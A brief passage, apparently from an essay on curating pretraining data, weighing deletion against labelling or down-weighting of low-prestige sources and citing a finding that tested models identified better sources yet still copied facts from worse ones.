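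This objection applies most strongly to deletion. A label keeps the forum user's warning in the training data, and a low weight preserves some of its influence. But keeping the text doesn't guarantee that the model will use the label sensibly. The models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could identify the better sources but still copied facts from the worst ones. After pretraining on labelled text, developers would probably have to train the model on examples in which the assistant relies on a well-supported claim from a low-prestige source and rejects a false one from a prestigious source.
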